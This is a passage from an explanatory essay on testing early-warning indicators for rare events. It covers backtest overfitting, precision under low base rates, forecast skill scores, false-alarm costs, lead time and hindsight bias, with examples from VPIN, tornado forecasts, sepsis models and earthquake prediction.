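To apply this to the Berkeley search, a researcher would need a benchmark, and realised volatility is the obvious choice. Versions with different windows predict different target events, so each of the four window lengths would need its own test of 4,000 versions. The artificial histories would have to draw the same dates for all 94 contracts. Otherwise, a crisis that hit many markets would count as many separate successes, and the evidence would look stronger than it is.

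The test should also include versions that people tried earlier. White notes that correcting for other researchers' snooping requires their results too. For VPIN, that would mean adding the tick-rule version and any others that its developers tried before publishing. Sullivan, Timmermann and White took this approach in *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*. An earlier study had tested 26 rules for trading shares on past prices, and they applied the reality check to a much wider set, using 100 years of daily data on the Dow, to account for all the rules from which the 26 had come.

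### The probability of backtest overfitting

López de Prado, who helped devise VPIN, also co-wrote *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014), which presents a well-known method for detecting the effects of such searches. Bailey and colleagues designed the method for investment strategies, where a researcher may try millions of rules on the same price history. They complain that researchers who publish backtests almost never report how many versions they tried. Wu and colleagues did report this number, along with the spread of all 16,000 scores, so readers can at least compare the best-scoring version with the rest.

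The probability of backtest overfitting is the chance that the version that did best on one part of the data will rank below the median on the rest. To estimate it, Bailey and colleagues divide the history into an even number of equal blocks. With four blocks, A, B, C and D, the researcher finds the best version on A and B and checks how it ranks on C and D. She repeats this for all six ways of choosing two blocks from four. If the winner ranks in the bottom half in three of the six, the estimated probability is 50 per cent, and past scores don't help her choose a version. In practice she would use more blocks, and 12 blocks give 924 splits. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting a strategy if the probability is above 5 per cent.

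They prefer this to holding out a single stretch of data, partly because researchers usually know what happened in that stretch. If the Berkeley team had held out the data from 2011 and 2012, they would still have known that markets were turbulent in August 2011. A single held-out period can also make a bad version look good or a good one look bad by chance. But the new method uses the same known history, so it can't remove hindsight from the choice of versions to try.

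Applying the method to VPIN would require every version's score in every block, which the Berkeley team could have saved during their search. Clustered alarms would be a problem. In the E-mini, 21 of the 28 alarm days fell within about eight weeks in 2008, so the half of the data without those weeks would have only about seven alarm days for ranking thousands of versions.

The method also compares the versions only with each other. A version that has to predict just the next four minutes would probably do best in both halves, because its task is easier. The estimated probability of overfitting would then be low, even if current volatility predicted those four minutes better than that version did. White's test is therefore more useful for judging VPIN, if the researcher fixes the target event first and uses realised volatility as the benchmark.

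## How many false alarms does a rare event allow?

For half of an indicator's alarms to be right, it can give only one false alarm for each event it catches. In a market that crashes once in five years, that means one false alarm in five years. VPIN would have given about 54 in five years if its threshold had been set at the level it reached just before the crash of 6 May 2010. An indicator with that many false alarms can still be useful, but only for triggering precautions that cost very little.

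### Bayes' theorem for alarms

Precision, the share of alarms that an event follows, depends on the base rate b, the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F. Bayes' theorem gives the relation:

precision = (H × b) / (H × b + F × (1 − b))

The numerator is the share of days with both an alarm and an event. The denominator adds the share of days with a false alarm, so it covers every day with an alarm. For the engineer's blackouts, the base rate was 2.5 per cent, the hit rate was 80 per cent and the false alarm rate was 10 per cent. The formula gives 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.0975), or 17 per cent, which matches her 8 hits in 47 alarms.

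Crashes are much rarer than her blackouts. Suppose a crash like that of 6 May happens on one trading day in 1,260, or about once every five years, and the alarm sounds when TR-VPIN rises above its level at 2:30 that afternoon. The hit rate is 100 per cent because the threshold comes from the crash. TR-VPIN had gone above that level on 4.3 per cent of earlier days. At the same rate, the other 1,259 days would bring 54 false alarms, so only 1 alarm in 55 (about 1.8 per cent) would be correct. The true figure could easily be several times higher or lower, since a single crash is too little evidence to estimate the base rate well.

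Rearranging the formula gives the highest false alarm rate that still allows a chosen precision, p:

F = H × b / (1 − b) × (1 − p) / p

For even odds, p is 0.5 and the last fraction equals 1. With a perfect hit rate, F is then 1 / 1,259, or 0.08 per cent.

| Precision wanted | Highest false alarm rate | False alarms allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.71% | 9 in five years |
| 25% | 0.24% | 3 in five years |
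| 50% | 0.08% | 1 in five years |
| 90% | 0.009% | 1 in 45 years |

An indicator that catches only half of the crashes can have only half as many false alarms as one that catches them all. VPIN would have to eliminate 53 of its 54 false alarms and still catch the 6 May crash. Raising the threshold can't achieve this, because any higher threshold would have missed that crash.

The same alarm would look much better if the target event were more common, as in the Berkeley search. Its precision would be about 8 per cent if crashes happened once a year and 54 per cent if they happened once a month.

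Dividing the hit rate by the false alarm rate gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely an alarm is before an event than at other times. Multiplying the odds of an event by this ratio gives the odds after an alarm. VPIN's ratio in this example is 1 / 0.043, or about 23, but even odds after an alarm would require a ratio of 1,259.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to the scores that US courts use when deciding whether to hold defendants before trial. Police re-arrest about 2 to 5 per cent of released defendants for a violent offence. At 3 per cent, a "high risk" label needs a likelihood ratio of 32 to be right half the time, but Pollanen estimates that current tools achieve only 2 to 6. By the formula above, at those ratios the label would be right for 6 to 16 per cent of the people who receive it.

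Pollanen also proves that rescaling a score can't improve this ratio if the new scale keeps the scores in the same order. Converting VPIN into percentiles keeps that order. A VPIN of 0.53 sounds more alarming when reported as "the 98.5th percentile", but the same days lie above both thresholds.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

Weather forecasters faced the problem of rare events in 1884. That spring, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast, usually twice a day, whether tornadoes would form in each of 18 districts east of the Rocky Mountains. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) combines Finley's results for March to May.

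| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley judged his forecasts by the percentage that were correct, which was 96.6 per cent overall. Two months after he published, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2 per cent of the time.

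Finley could also have raised his accuracy by cancelling tornado forecasts at random. He forecast about twice as many tornadoes as people reported. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, calculates that if Finley had tossed a coin after each tornado forecast and cancelled about half of them, his accuracy would have risen to 97.4 per cent, while his hit rate would have fallen from 55 to 27 per cent.

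Finley's forecasts were still useful. He caught 28 of the 51 tornadoes, with a false alarm rate of 2.6 per cent. His likelihood ratio was 21, close to VPIN's 23, but 28 per cent of his alarms were right, compared with 1.8 per cent of VPIN's, because tornadoes were about 23 times as common in his table as crashes are in the VPIN example. He may have done slightly better than the table shows, because he thought his 800 or so reporting stations were too few to notice every tornado.

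Skill scores try to give such forecasts fair credit by comparing them with a reference. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who does no better than the reference scores 0. The Heidke score, which the mathematician M. H. Doolittle published in 1888, uses random forecasts as the reference. Someone who issued 100 tornado forecasts at random would expect 1.8 hits and 2,653.8 correct silences, for an accuracy of 94.74 per cent. Finley's score is therefore

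(96.61 − 94.74) / (100 − 94.74) = 0.36

The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a simpler score in 1884, the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. Finley's forecasts score 0.549 − 0.026, or 0.52. Peirce interpreted the score as the share of infallible forecasts in a mix of infallible and random ones that would produce the same table. Always forecasting "no tornado" scores 0 on both measures.

False alarms affect the two scores very differently. The table shows how each score would have changed if Finley had given twice as many false alarms, and it includes the VPIN example from above.

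| Measure | Finley | Finley with 144 false alarms | VPIN example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 94.0% | 95.7% |
| Precision | 28% | 16% | 1.8% |
| Peirce score | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Heidke score | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Critical success index | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Doubling the false alarms hardly changes the Peirce score, because the score divides them by the 2,752 periods without a tornado. Stephenson considers this a weakness. VPIN's Peirce score is almost perfect, even though 54 of its 55 alarms are false. The problem is visible in the Heidke score, but Doolittle had a low opinion of that score. He objected to averaging easy and difficult forecasts at all, and wrote that correcting such an average for chance "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

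Gilbert's critical success index, designed for rare events, divides the hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms, so Finley scores 28 / 123, or 0.23. It leaves out correct forecasts of no event, which is useful for modern tornado warnings. As Glahn (2005) points out, nobody knows how many times forecasters correctly predicted no tornado, and the number would be large enough to dominate a measure such as the Heidke score. But Gilbert saw that his index depends on how common the event is, so it can't fairly compare tornado forecasts with rain forecasts. He devised a second version that subtracts the hits expected by chance, which lowers Finley's score to 0.22.

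Stephenson prefers the odds ratio, which doesn't depend on the base rate. The odds of a tornado were 28 to 72 after a tornado forecast and 23 to 2,680 otherwise, and the first odds are 45 times the second. This is good evidence that Finley had skill. The odds that a tornado forecast would be a hit were still about 5 to 2 against, but CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* misreads the ratio as odds of 45 to 1 in favor. The odds ratio is also useless for the VPIN example, where it is infinite because there are no misses. Stephenson warns that it has no meaning when any cell of the table is zero.

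### ROC and precision-recall curves

All of these scores measure an indicator's performance at one threshold. Researchers often prefer to assess every threshold at once with an ROC curve, which plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold falls. The area under the curve, which is the C-statistic used for heart disease, is the chance that a randomly chosen event has a higher reading than a randomly chosen non-event.

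The area under the ROC curve doesn't depend on the base rate, so it can be high even when precision is poor. With a single crash, the area is the share of other days that had a lower reading. For VPIN that share is 0.957, which most researchers would call outstanding, but the threshold that catches the crash still has a precision of 1.8 per cent. For an event this rare, an alarm is right at least half the time only if the false positive rate is at most 0.08 per cent, a range too narrow to see on an ROC plot.

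A precision-recall curve shows the effect of false alarms by plotting precision against the hit rate, which machine-learning researchers call recall. The area under the curve is roughly the average precision across hit rates. The engineer's alarm, with its hit rate of 80 per cent and false alarm rate of 10 per cent, would be the same point on an ROC plot whether blackouts came on 50 or 5 per cent of evenings, but its precision would drop from 89 per cent to 30 per cent. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC plots mislead people when events are rare because a low false alarm rate sounds more reassuring than it should.

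The lower precision in the second case doesn't make the alarm worse. A useless indicator has a precision equal to the base rate, so 30 per cent is about six times what a useless indicator would achieve when blackouts happen on 5 per cent of evenings, while 89 per cent is less than twice that when they happen on half. Average precision also depends on the base rate, so using it to compare indicators tested on events of different rarity is misleading.

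McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute the common view that precision-recall curves are better whenever events are rare, in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They prove that the areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves differ mainly in how they weigh mistakes. Swapping a quiet day with the event ranked just below it improves the ROC area by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but improves the precision-recall area more near the top. The precision-recall area therefore suits someone who can respond to only a few of the highest readings. If a missed event would be a disaster, the events with low readings matter most, and the precision-recall area gives them little weight however rare they are.

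McDermott and colleagues also found that the precision-recall area favours groups in which events are more common. In one simulation, they repeatedly chose the better of several rankings for two groups with base rates of 5 and 1 per cent. Choosing by the precision-recall area improved the ranking for the 5 per cent group and worsened it for the other. An indicator tuned this way on many markets could improve in the crisis-prone ones and get worse in the rest.

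Precision-recall curves are also imprecise when estimated from a small sample with few events, as *Resolving power* (2023) notes. With only one crash, VPIN's average precision is 1 / 55.

Neither area shows how much work the false alarms would create. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) makes the same point about software that looks for early cancer in the esophagus. An exchange considering VPIN would learn more from "about 11 false alarms a year and one crash in five years" than from either area.

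### When is a 2 per cent alarm worth acting on?

Whether 11 false alarms a year is too many depends on what people do when the alarm sounds. Let C be the cost of a precaution and L the loss it would avoid if the event happened. Acting costs C every time. Not acting costs L with probability p, or p × L on average. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when

p > C / L

This is the cost-loss rule. Suppose an exchange has an alarm with a precision of 2 per cent and can respond in either of two ways. (The costs are invented.)

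| Response | Cost per alarm (C) | Loss avoided in a crash (L) | C / L | Average saving per alarm at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put extra staff on watch | $5,000 | $1 million | 0.5% | $20,000 |
| Halt trading for an hour | $10 million | $100 million | 10% | $2 million |

Extra staff would save four times what they cost. Halting the market does far more good in a real crash, but 55 halts over five years would cost $550 million to avoid a single loss of $100 million. VPIN might therefore justify a closer look at the market, but hardly the automatic halts that its developers suggested in their patent application.

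The rule compares average costs, so a firm that one crash would bankrupt may reasonably act at a lower probability. L should include only the damage that the precaution would prevent. If a halt only delayed the fall, it could be a poor choice even after a very reliable alarm.

Finley's table shows how the same forecasts can be valuable to one person and useless to another. The next table gives the total cost over his 2,803 forecasts, assuming that each precaution costs one unit and prevents the whole loss.

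| Loss from an unprepared tornado | C / L | Never prepare | Follow Finley | Always prepare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 50% | 102 | 146 | 2,803 |
| 10 units | 10% | 510 | 330 | 2,803 |
| 200 units | 0.5% | 10,200 | 4,700 | 2,803 |

Only the person in the middle row should act on Finley's forecasts. A tornado followed 28 per cent of his tornado forecasts and 0.85 per cent of his other forecasts, so they can change a decision only when C / L lies between those two figures. If C / L is higher, the precaution isn't worth taking even when he forecasts a tornado, and if it is lower, the precaution is worth taking every day.

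A forecaster whose users resemble the person in the bottom row should lower the threshold and accept more false alarms. CAWCR gives the example of fog at airports, where missing fog is so costly that deliberately forecasting it too often may be justified.

People in Finley's day understood that a forecast's value depends on what its users would otherwise do. Murphy describes an 1890 paper by Nichols, who wanted to compare the gains from official forecasts with those from popular knowledge and ordinary weather signs. By the same test, a VPIN alarm that adds no information to what its users already have has no value in deciding whether to take a precaution, even a cheap one.

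### Alarm fatigue

The cost-loss rule assumes that people respond to the 55th alarm as readily as to the first. If people have learned from earlier alarms to ignore later ones, the indicator's hit rate will overstate the protection it gives.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, measured alert fatigue in 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York. Their records covered almost 1.3 million computer reminders about vaccines, screening and other care between 2010 and 2013. Clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10 per cent for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year.

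Ancker and colleagues used repeated reminders as a proxy for false alarms, because they had too many reminders to check which were useful. They found no sign that six newly introduced reminders became less effective over time. So the number of uninformative reminders seems to matter more than how long people have been seeing them, although the clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in other ways.

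Studies of tornado warnings are closer to the problem of rare disasters, but their results conflict on whether false alarms do harm. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compares areas of the United States from 1986 to 2004. Where the false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from a tornado were 12 to 29 per cent higher. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people within a month of severe weather and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. But Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern states and found no such relation.

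People in both surveys overestimated how accurate warnings were. In Trainor and colleagues' survey, 65 per cent rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10, although most areas had a false alarm ratio above 50 per cent. People who don't notice that an alarm was false have less reason to distrust the next one. Traders would probably notice every false alarm that halted the market, because the halt would cost them money.

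## How early must a warning come?

A warning has to come early enough for people to receive it, decide what to do and finish doing it before the failure begins. The time left after those steps is the useful lead time:

useful lead time = time from alarm to event − data delay − decision time − action time

A negative result means the alarm came too late for that response, though a faster response might still help. Published lead times are often longer than the useful ones, because they leave out the last two steps or because a backtest dated the alarm earlier than it could have been raised. Some cascades begin so suddenly that no indicator could have warned of them.

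### A trading halt and a bank buffer

If an exchange had treated VPIN's 2:30 reading on 6 May 2010 as an alarm, it would have had 11 minutes to check the reading and stop trading before the steepest part of the fall began.

Banking crises build up more slowly. One proposed indicator is the credit-to-GDP gap, which measures how far lending to households and companies, as a share of the economy's annual output, has risen above its long-run trend. Under international banking rules, the gap is a guide to when banks should build a "countercyclical buffer" of extra capital to absorb losses. Edge and Meisenzahl (2011) explain in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time* that US credit figures come out about two and a half months after the quarter they describe, and that banks then have a year to build the buffer.

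The table works through both cases. (The decision times, the other delays for the halt and the date of the banking crisis are invented.)

| | Trading halt | Bank buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm to event | 11 minutes | 24 months |
| Data delay | 1 minute | 2.5 months |
| Decision time | 5 minutes | 3 months |
| Action time | 2 minutes | 12 months |
| Useful lead time | 3 minutes | 6.5 months |

VPIN's developers claimed two hours of warning, which would have left 112 minutes. The exchange could save five minutes by making the halt automatic, but then nobody would check for a false alarm. If the alarm came less than 17.5 months before the crisis, the banks would not have time to build the full buffer, though they might build part of it.

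### Does the cascade give any advance sign?

During a hot week, the load on the town's transformers climbs day by day, so the engineer's five o'clock reading may rise before a blackout. But if a lorry crashes into a transformer at seven and causes a blackout, no reading taken at five can warn her of it.

The best-known theory of early warning signs concerns gradual failures. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) argue in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* that very different systems behave alike as they approach a tipping point, a threshold beyond which they shift abruptly to another state. The systems recover more slowly from even small disturbances, which is called critical slowing down. Similarly, a marble takes longer to roll back after a push in a shallow bowl than in a steep one, and a system near a tipping point is like a marble in an almost flat bowl.

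Few people can push an economy or a lake to see how fast it recovers, but small disturbances happen all the time, and slow recovery changes the pattern they leave. Let yₙ be the system's distance from its balance point at step n. In the simplest model,

yₙ₊₁ = a × yₙ + σ × εₙ

where ε is a random shock with a standard deviation of 1, σ sets the size of the shocks, and a is the share of a disturbance that remains one step later. The same a is also the autocorrelation, which is the correlation between each reading and the one before. Once the fluctuations have settled into a steady pattern, their variance V must satisfy V = a²V + σ², so

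V = σ² / (1 − a²)

As recovery slows, a approaches 1 and the variance grows without limit.

| Autocorrelation (a) | Steps until half of a disturbance has gone | Variance, in multiples of σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

Scheffer and colleagues simulated a harvested population. When they raised the maximum harvest rate from 1 to 2.6, which brought the population closer to collapse, autocorrelation rose from 0.76 to 0.90 and standard deviation from 0.016 to 0.091.

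The theory has also passed a demanding test on a real lake. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes how ecologists added top predators over three years to destabilise the lake's food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing. The comparison lake makes this much better evidence than a backtest. But the food web was already reorganising when the signs appeared, so they gave less warning, and perhaps none, of the start of the change.

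Slower recovery from small disturbances doesn't always mean that a collapse is coming. Kefi (2013) shows that it also happens when a system becomes more sensitive to disturbances without nearing a tipping point, so an alarm based on it can be false. Such an alarm can also miss events. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) notes that variance may not rise before a tipping point, and that some sudden transitions may give no warning. A large enough shock can cause a system to collapse even if it was far from a threshold and recovering from small disturbances as quickly as before.

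In *Where does the criticality live?*, Garcia Seuma (2026) looked for slowing down before seven crashes in Bitcoin futures between 2022 and 2025. Many traders in this market use borrowed money. When a trader's losses pass a limit, the exchange sells the position automatically, which lowers the price and pushes other traders past their limits. In the largest of these cascades, on 10 October 2025, exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions in a few hours.

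Garcia Seuma tested each crash with 39 combinations of settings. Before five of the crashes, the price's autocorrelation rose significantly in 67 to 85 per cent of the combinations. Before the other two, which both followed surprise news about tariffs, it rose significantly in only 3 and 10 per cent. This fits the theory, but Garcia Seuma classified the crashes as gradual or sudden after seeing the results, and presents the classification as a hypothesis to test on new crashes. It is also unclear how often autocorrelation rises when no crash follows.

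Taken alone, the October 2025 crash would have suggested that the warning came from borrowing, because autocorrelation rose in 23 of the 39 combinations for the total value of open contracts but in only 4 for the price. For the August 2024 crash, it rose in 3 combinations for the value of open contracts and 28 for the price. The only consistent sign was that the balance between buying and selling became less variable before all six crashes with data, whereas the theory predicts more variation. Compared with 300 ordinary moments, the six results together were very unlikely to be due to chance, but two were unremarkable individually, so this sign is too weak to serve as an alarm.

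When a failure needs both a slow build-up and a sudden trigger, as in the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the lead time depends on when the trigger happens to come.

### Readings that nobody had at the time

Look-ahead can make a warning seem earlier or clearer than it was. The credit-to-GDP gap is vulnerable to this because the latest part of a trend is hard to estimate without knowing what comes next. Suppose credit is 160 per cent of GDP and a regulator puts the trend at 155, for a gap of 5 points. If a crisis follows and credit shrinks, someone who later fits a smooth trend to the whole history will draw it lower, perhaps at 150 for the same date. The gap for that date is then 10 points instead of 5, because the new trend takes in the fall in credit after the crisis.

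Edge and Meisenzahl compared the gap that US regulators could have calculated in each quarter with the gap for the same quarter based on all the data up to the end of 2010. The revisions were about as large as the gap itself. With most methods of estimating the trend, the two versions had opposite signs in 25 to 40 per cent of quarters. The revisions were nearly as large when Edge and Meisenzahl used the corrected statistics but cut them off at each quarter, so they came mainly from re-estimating the trend with later data, not from corrections to the published statistics.

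If regulators had demanded extra capital whenever the real-time gap was in the top tenth of its past values, at most 40 per cent of the quarters that triggered the demand would still have qualified in the final version of the data. Under several methods, regulators would have demanded extra capital between 2001 and 2003, when the final figures did not justify it.

This shows that the final gap is a poor record of what regulators would have seen. The real-time gap may still predict crises, and its defenders argue that it does. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, a reply to critics, calls the gap a robust single indicator across many countries and crises. Giese argues that it gave advance signals of past crises in the UK, where Edge and Meisenzahl's criticism does not appear to matter much.

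A fair backtest calculates each reading using only figures that were public at the time. In the bank example, if the alarm appears nine months earlier in the final data than in the real-time data, the useful lead time was −2.5 months, not 6.5.

### Alarms that follow people's reactions

An indicator can also seem early because it detects the reactions of people who have already noticed the danger. For example, many US hospitals adopted the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It gave each patient a new risk score every 20 minutes, based partly on whether the patient was receiving antibiotics, which doctors give when they suspect sepsis.

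Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested this version on 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan between 2018 and 2020, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. They took each patient's highest score up to one of three moments.

| Scores included | C-statistic | Hit rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
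| Until the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last C-statistic is slightly worse than random guessing, so the model did not help before clinicians had acted. In 85 per cent of cases, they had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the definition of sepsis. The median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before that point. An alarm that sounded at every antibiotic order would seem to have almost an hour of lead time but would give the doctor no new information.

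Hospitals also have less data on a patient early in the stay, which explains some of the decline in the table. A simple model that ignored clinicians' orders also got worse between the second and third tests, falling from 0.60 to 0.51, though the Epic model fell further.

Kamran and colleagues' result no longer describes the current software. Epic released a second version in 2022, and Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. When they used only scores from before clinicians first showed suspicion of sepsis, the C-statistic was between 0.80 and 0.90. Correct alarms preceded that suspicion by a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the health system. Precision was still low, with 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients developing sepsis at thresholds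 that caught 60 per cent of cases. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

The second version's measured performance also depends on how researchers score it. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. Scoring each stay once, by its highest reading, gave a C-statistic of 0.86 and six false alerts for every correct one. Scoring each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours gave a C-statistic of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every correct one. The first method relies on hindsight because, for patients who developed sepsis, it counts only the last eight hours before onset, which doctors can't identify at the time, and discards any earlier false alarms. Wong and colleagues found a smaller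 drop, perhaps because their four health systems had each tuned the model to local patients.

A median lead time can hide many late alarms. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, an alert preceded 62 per cent of sepsis cases by a median of two hours, but a quarter of those alerts came 45 minutes or less before onset. If a hospital needs 45 minutes to respond, the alert came early enough in only about 46 per cent of cases. A test should therefore count an alarm as a hit only if it leaves enough time to act.

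Lead time also depends on how researchers date the start of the event. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports median lead times of 1.4, 3.4 and 4.5 hours for the same model under three definitions. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met a standard definition. An alert 3 hours before the patient met that definition would therefore come 4 hours after the clinicians would have started treatment, though clinicians reading a case summary may suspect sepsis sooner than they would on a busy ward.

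### The Molchan diagram

An analyst can make any alarm succeed by letting it last long enough. Earthquake researchers guard against this with the Molchan diagram, which plots the share of events missed against the share of time under alarm. *Space-Time Earthquake Prediction* (Molchan, 2008) explains the diagram's properties.

An alarm that is never on misses every event, and one that is always on misses none. These are two opposite corners of the diagram, and random alarms fall on the straight line between them, where

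share of events missed + share of time under alarm = 1

An alarm that is on at random for 30 per cent of the time misses about 70 per cent of events. A useful indicator lies below the line for random alarms. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) describes how lowering the threshold step by step traces a curve across the diagram. The area above the curve is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect predictor.

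Suppose a worthless indicator gives ten non-overlapping alarms in five years (1,260 trading days). Its expected hit rate depends only on how long each alarm lasts.

| Each alarm lasts | Share of time under alarm | Expected hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 21 days (about a month) | 17% | 17% |
| 63 days (about three months) | 50% | 50% |
| 126 days (about six months) | 100% | 100% |

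All four versions lie on the line. The longer alarms also appear to give more lead time, because a crash may come months after they start.

An alarm with no end date is even harder to prove wrong. If crashes happen at random, once every five years on average, the chance of at least one within T years is 1 − e^(−T/5), which is 18 per cent for one year, 63 per cent for five and 95 per cent for 15. Someone who predicts a crash and keeps waiting will almost certainly be right eventually, and can then claim to have given years of warning. An alarm therefore needs an expiry date that is set in advance.

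With few events, an indicator may fall below the line by luck. Zechar and Jordan (2008), in *Testing Alarm-Based Earthquake Predictions*, check this with the binomial distribution. If alarms cover a share τ of the time, the chance that random alarms would catch at least h of N events is

Σ C(N, n) × τⁿ × (1 − τ)ᴺ⁻ⁿ, summed over n from h to N

Suppose an indicator catches seven of ten events. If its alarms were on half the time, random alarms with the same total duration would have a 17 per cent chance of catching at least seven. That chance falls to 1 per cent if the alarms were on 30 per cent of the time.

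An indicator can also fall below the line just by flagging places where events are already known to be common. An alarm that is always on in Japan and off in Britain covers a small part of the world and catches many earthquakes, but it doesn't predict when any of them will happen. Molchan shows that random alarms are sure to stay on the line only if each region is weighted by its usual rate of earthquakes.

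The same weighting works for time. The engineer's alarm sounded on 47 of 400 evenings, or 12 per cent, and missed 20 per cent of the blackouts, so it fell far below the line. But every blackout came on one of the 50 evenings with a heat forecast. If each evening is weighted by the risk its forecast implies, those 50 evenings make up all of the weighted time, and her alarm covered 40 of them, or 80 per cent. Adding the 20 per cent of blackouts it missed gives 100 per cent, so her alarm is on the line.

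## What kind of test keeps hindsight out?

The best protection against hindsight is a prospective test, in which researchers fix the indicator, the threshold and the target event before the outcomes happen, then score every period, including those without the event. Earthquake researchers have run such tests since 2006. Several of their models did well, but some that had looked better than a simple benchmark on past data did not clearly beat it on new data. Weaker designs can still help researchers choose which indicators to test prospectively.

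### Why past disasters look predictable

A researcher who studies only past disasters learns how often a signal came before a disaster, but a forecaster needs to know how often a disaster follows the signal. Confusing the two is called the prosecutor's fallacy. Suppose one person in a million matches a witness's description of a thief, and 5 million people live in the area. Besides the thief, about five innocent people will match, so if the match is the only evidence, a suspect has about a one in six chance of being guilty. A prosecutor commits the fallacy by telling the jury that the chance of innocence is one in a million.

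A collection of disasters gives only the hit rate, so a researcher who wants to measure precision also has to count the quiet periods in which the signal appeared.

Selecting only cases that ended in disaster can also create a signal that would otherwise be absent. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) showed this with a simulated animal population. When there are n animals, births occur at a rate of 500n² / (n² + 200²) and deaths at a rate of 0.5n + 180. The population tends to grow from 400 animals, when there are 400 births for every 380 deaths, and to die out from 200, when there are 250 births for every 280 deaths. It normally stays near 504 animals, where births and deaths balance, and its point of no return is about 250.

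Boettiger and Hastings ran 20,000 copies of this population under constant conditions, so no tipping point was approaching. By chance, 266 copies (1.3 per cent) collapsed. The researchers took the readings leading up to each collapse, stopping while the population was still above the point of no return. They calculated the variance and autocorrelation, the usual signs of critical slowing down, over a moving window half as long as the series.

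Kendall's τ measured the trend in each indicator. It is the share of pairs of readings in which the later one is higher, minus the share in which it is lower. For the readings 1, 3, 2 and 4, five of the six pairs rise and one falls, so τ is 4/6, or 0.67. In the copies that collapsed, τ tended to be higher for both indicators than in a random sample of all the copies. Someone with records of only the 266 collapses could easily have concluded that the indicators warned of a tipping point. A second population model produced a similar bias.

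The bias arises because a healthy population tends to recover from losses, so it can reach the point of no return only through a rapid run of bad luck. During that run, successive low readings raise the autocorrelation, and their distance from the usual level raises the variance. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2013) gives the expected wait for a chance excursion of size L as proportional to exp(L² / σ²), where σ is the strength of the random shocks, while the time the excursion takes grows only with log(L / σ). If L rises from 2σ to 4σ, the wait becomes about 160,000 times as long, but the excursion takes only twice as long.

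Drake suggested that forecasters could use this pattern to predict chance collapses. Boettiger and Hastings replied by repeating the analysis on a system with only one stable state, which has no other state to collapse into. The indicators tended to rise before its large deviations too. A population that has drifted close to the point of no return is in more danger, but an observer can see that from the number of animals. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) makes a related distinction by treating a rare excursion as a possible sign that a system may escape its current state, but not as evidence that the state itself is becoming less stable.

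The simulations show that a record of one collapse may not be enough to tell bad luck from worsening conditions. They do not prove that the signals found before real disasters were due to chance. Experiments with several copies of a system avoid the problem, because researchers can compare the copies they disturb with those they leave alone.

### The forecaster's dilemma

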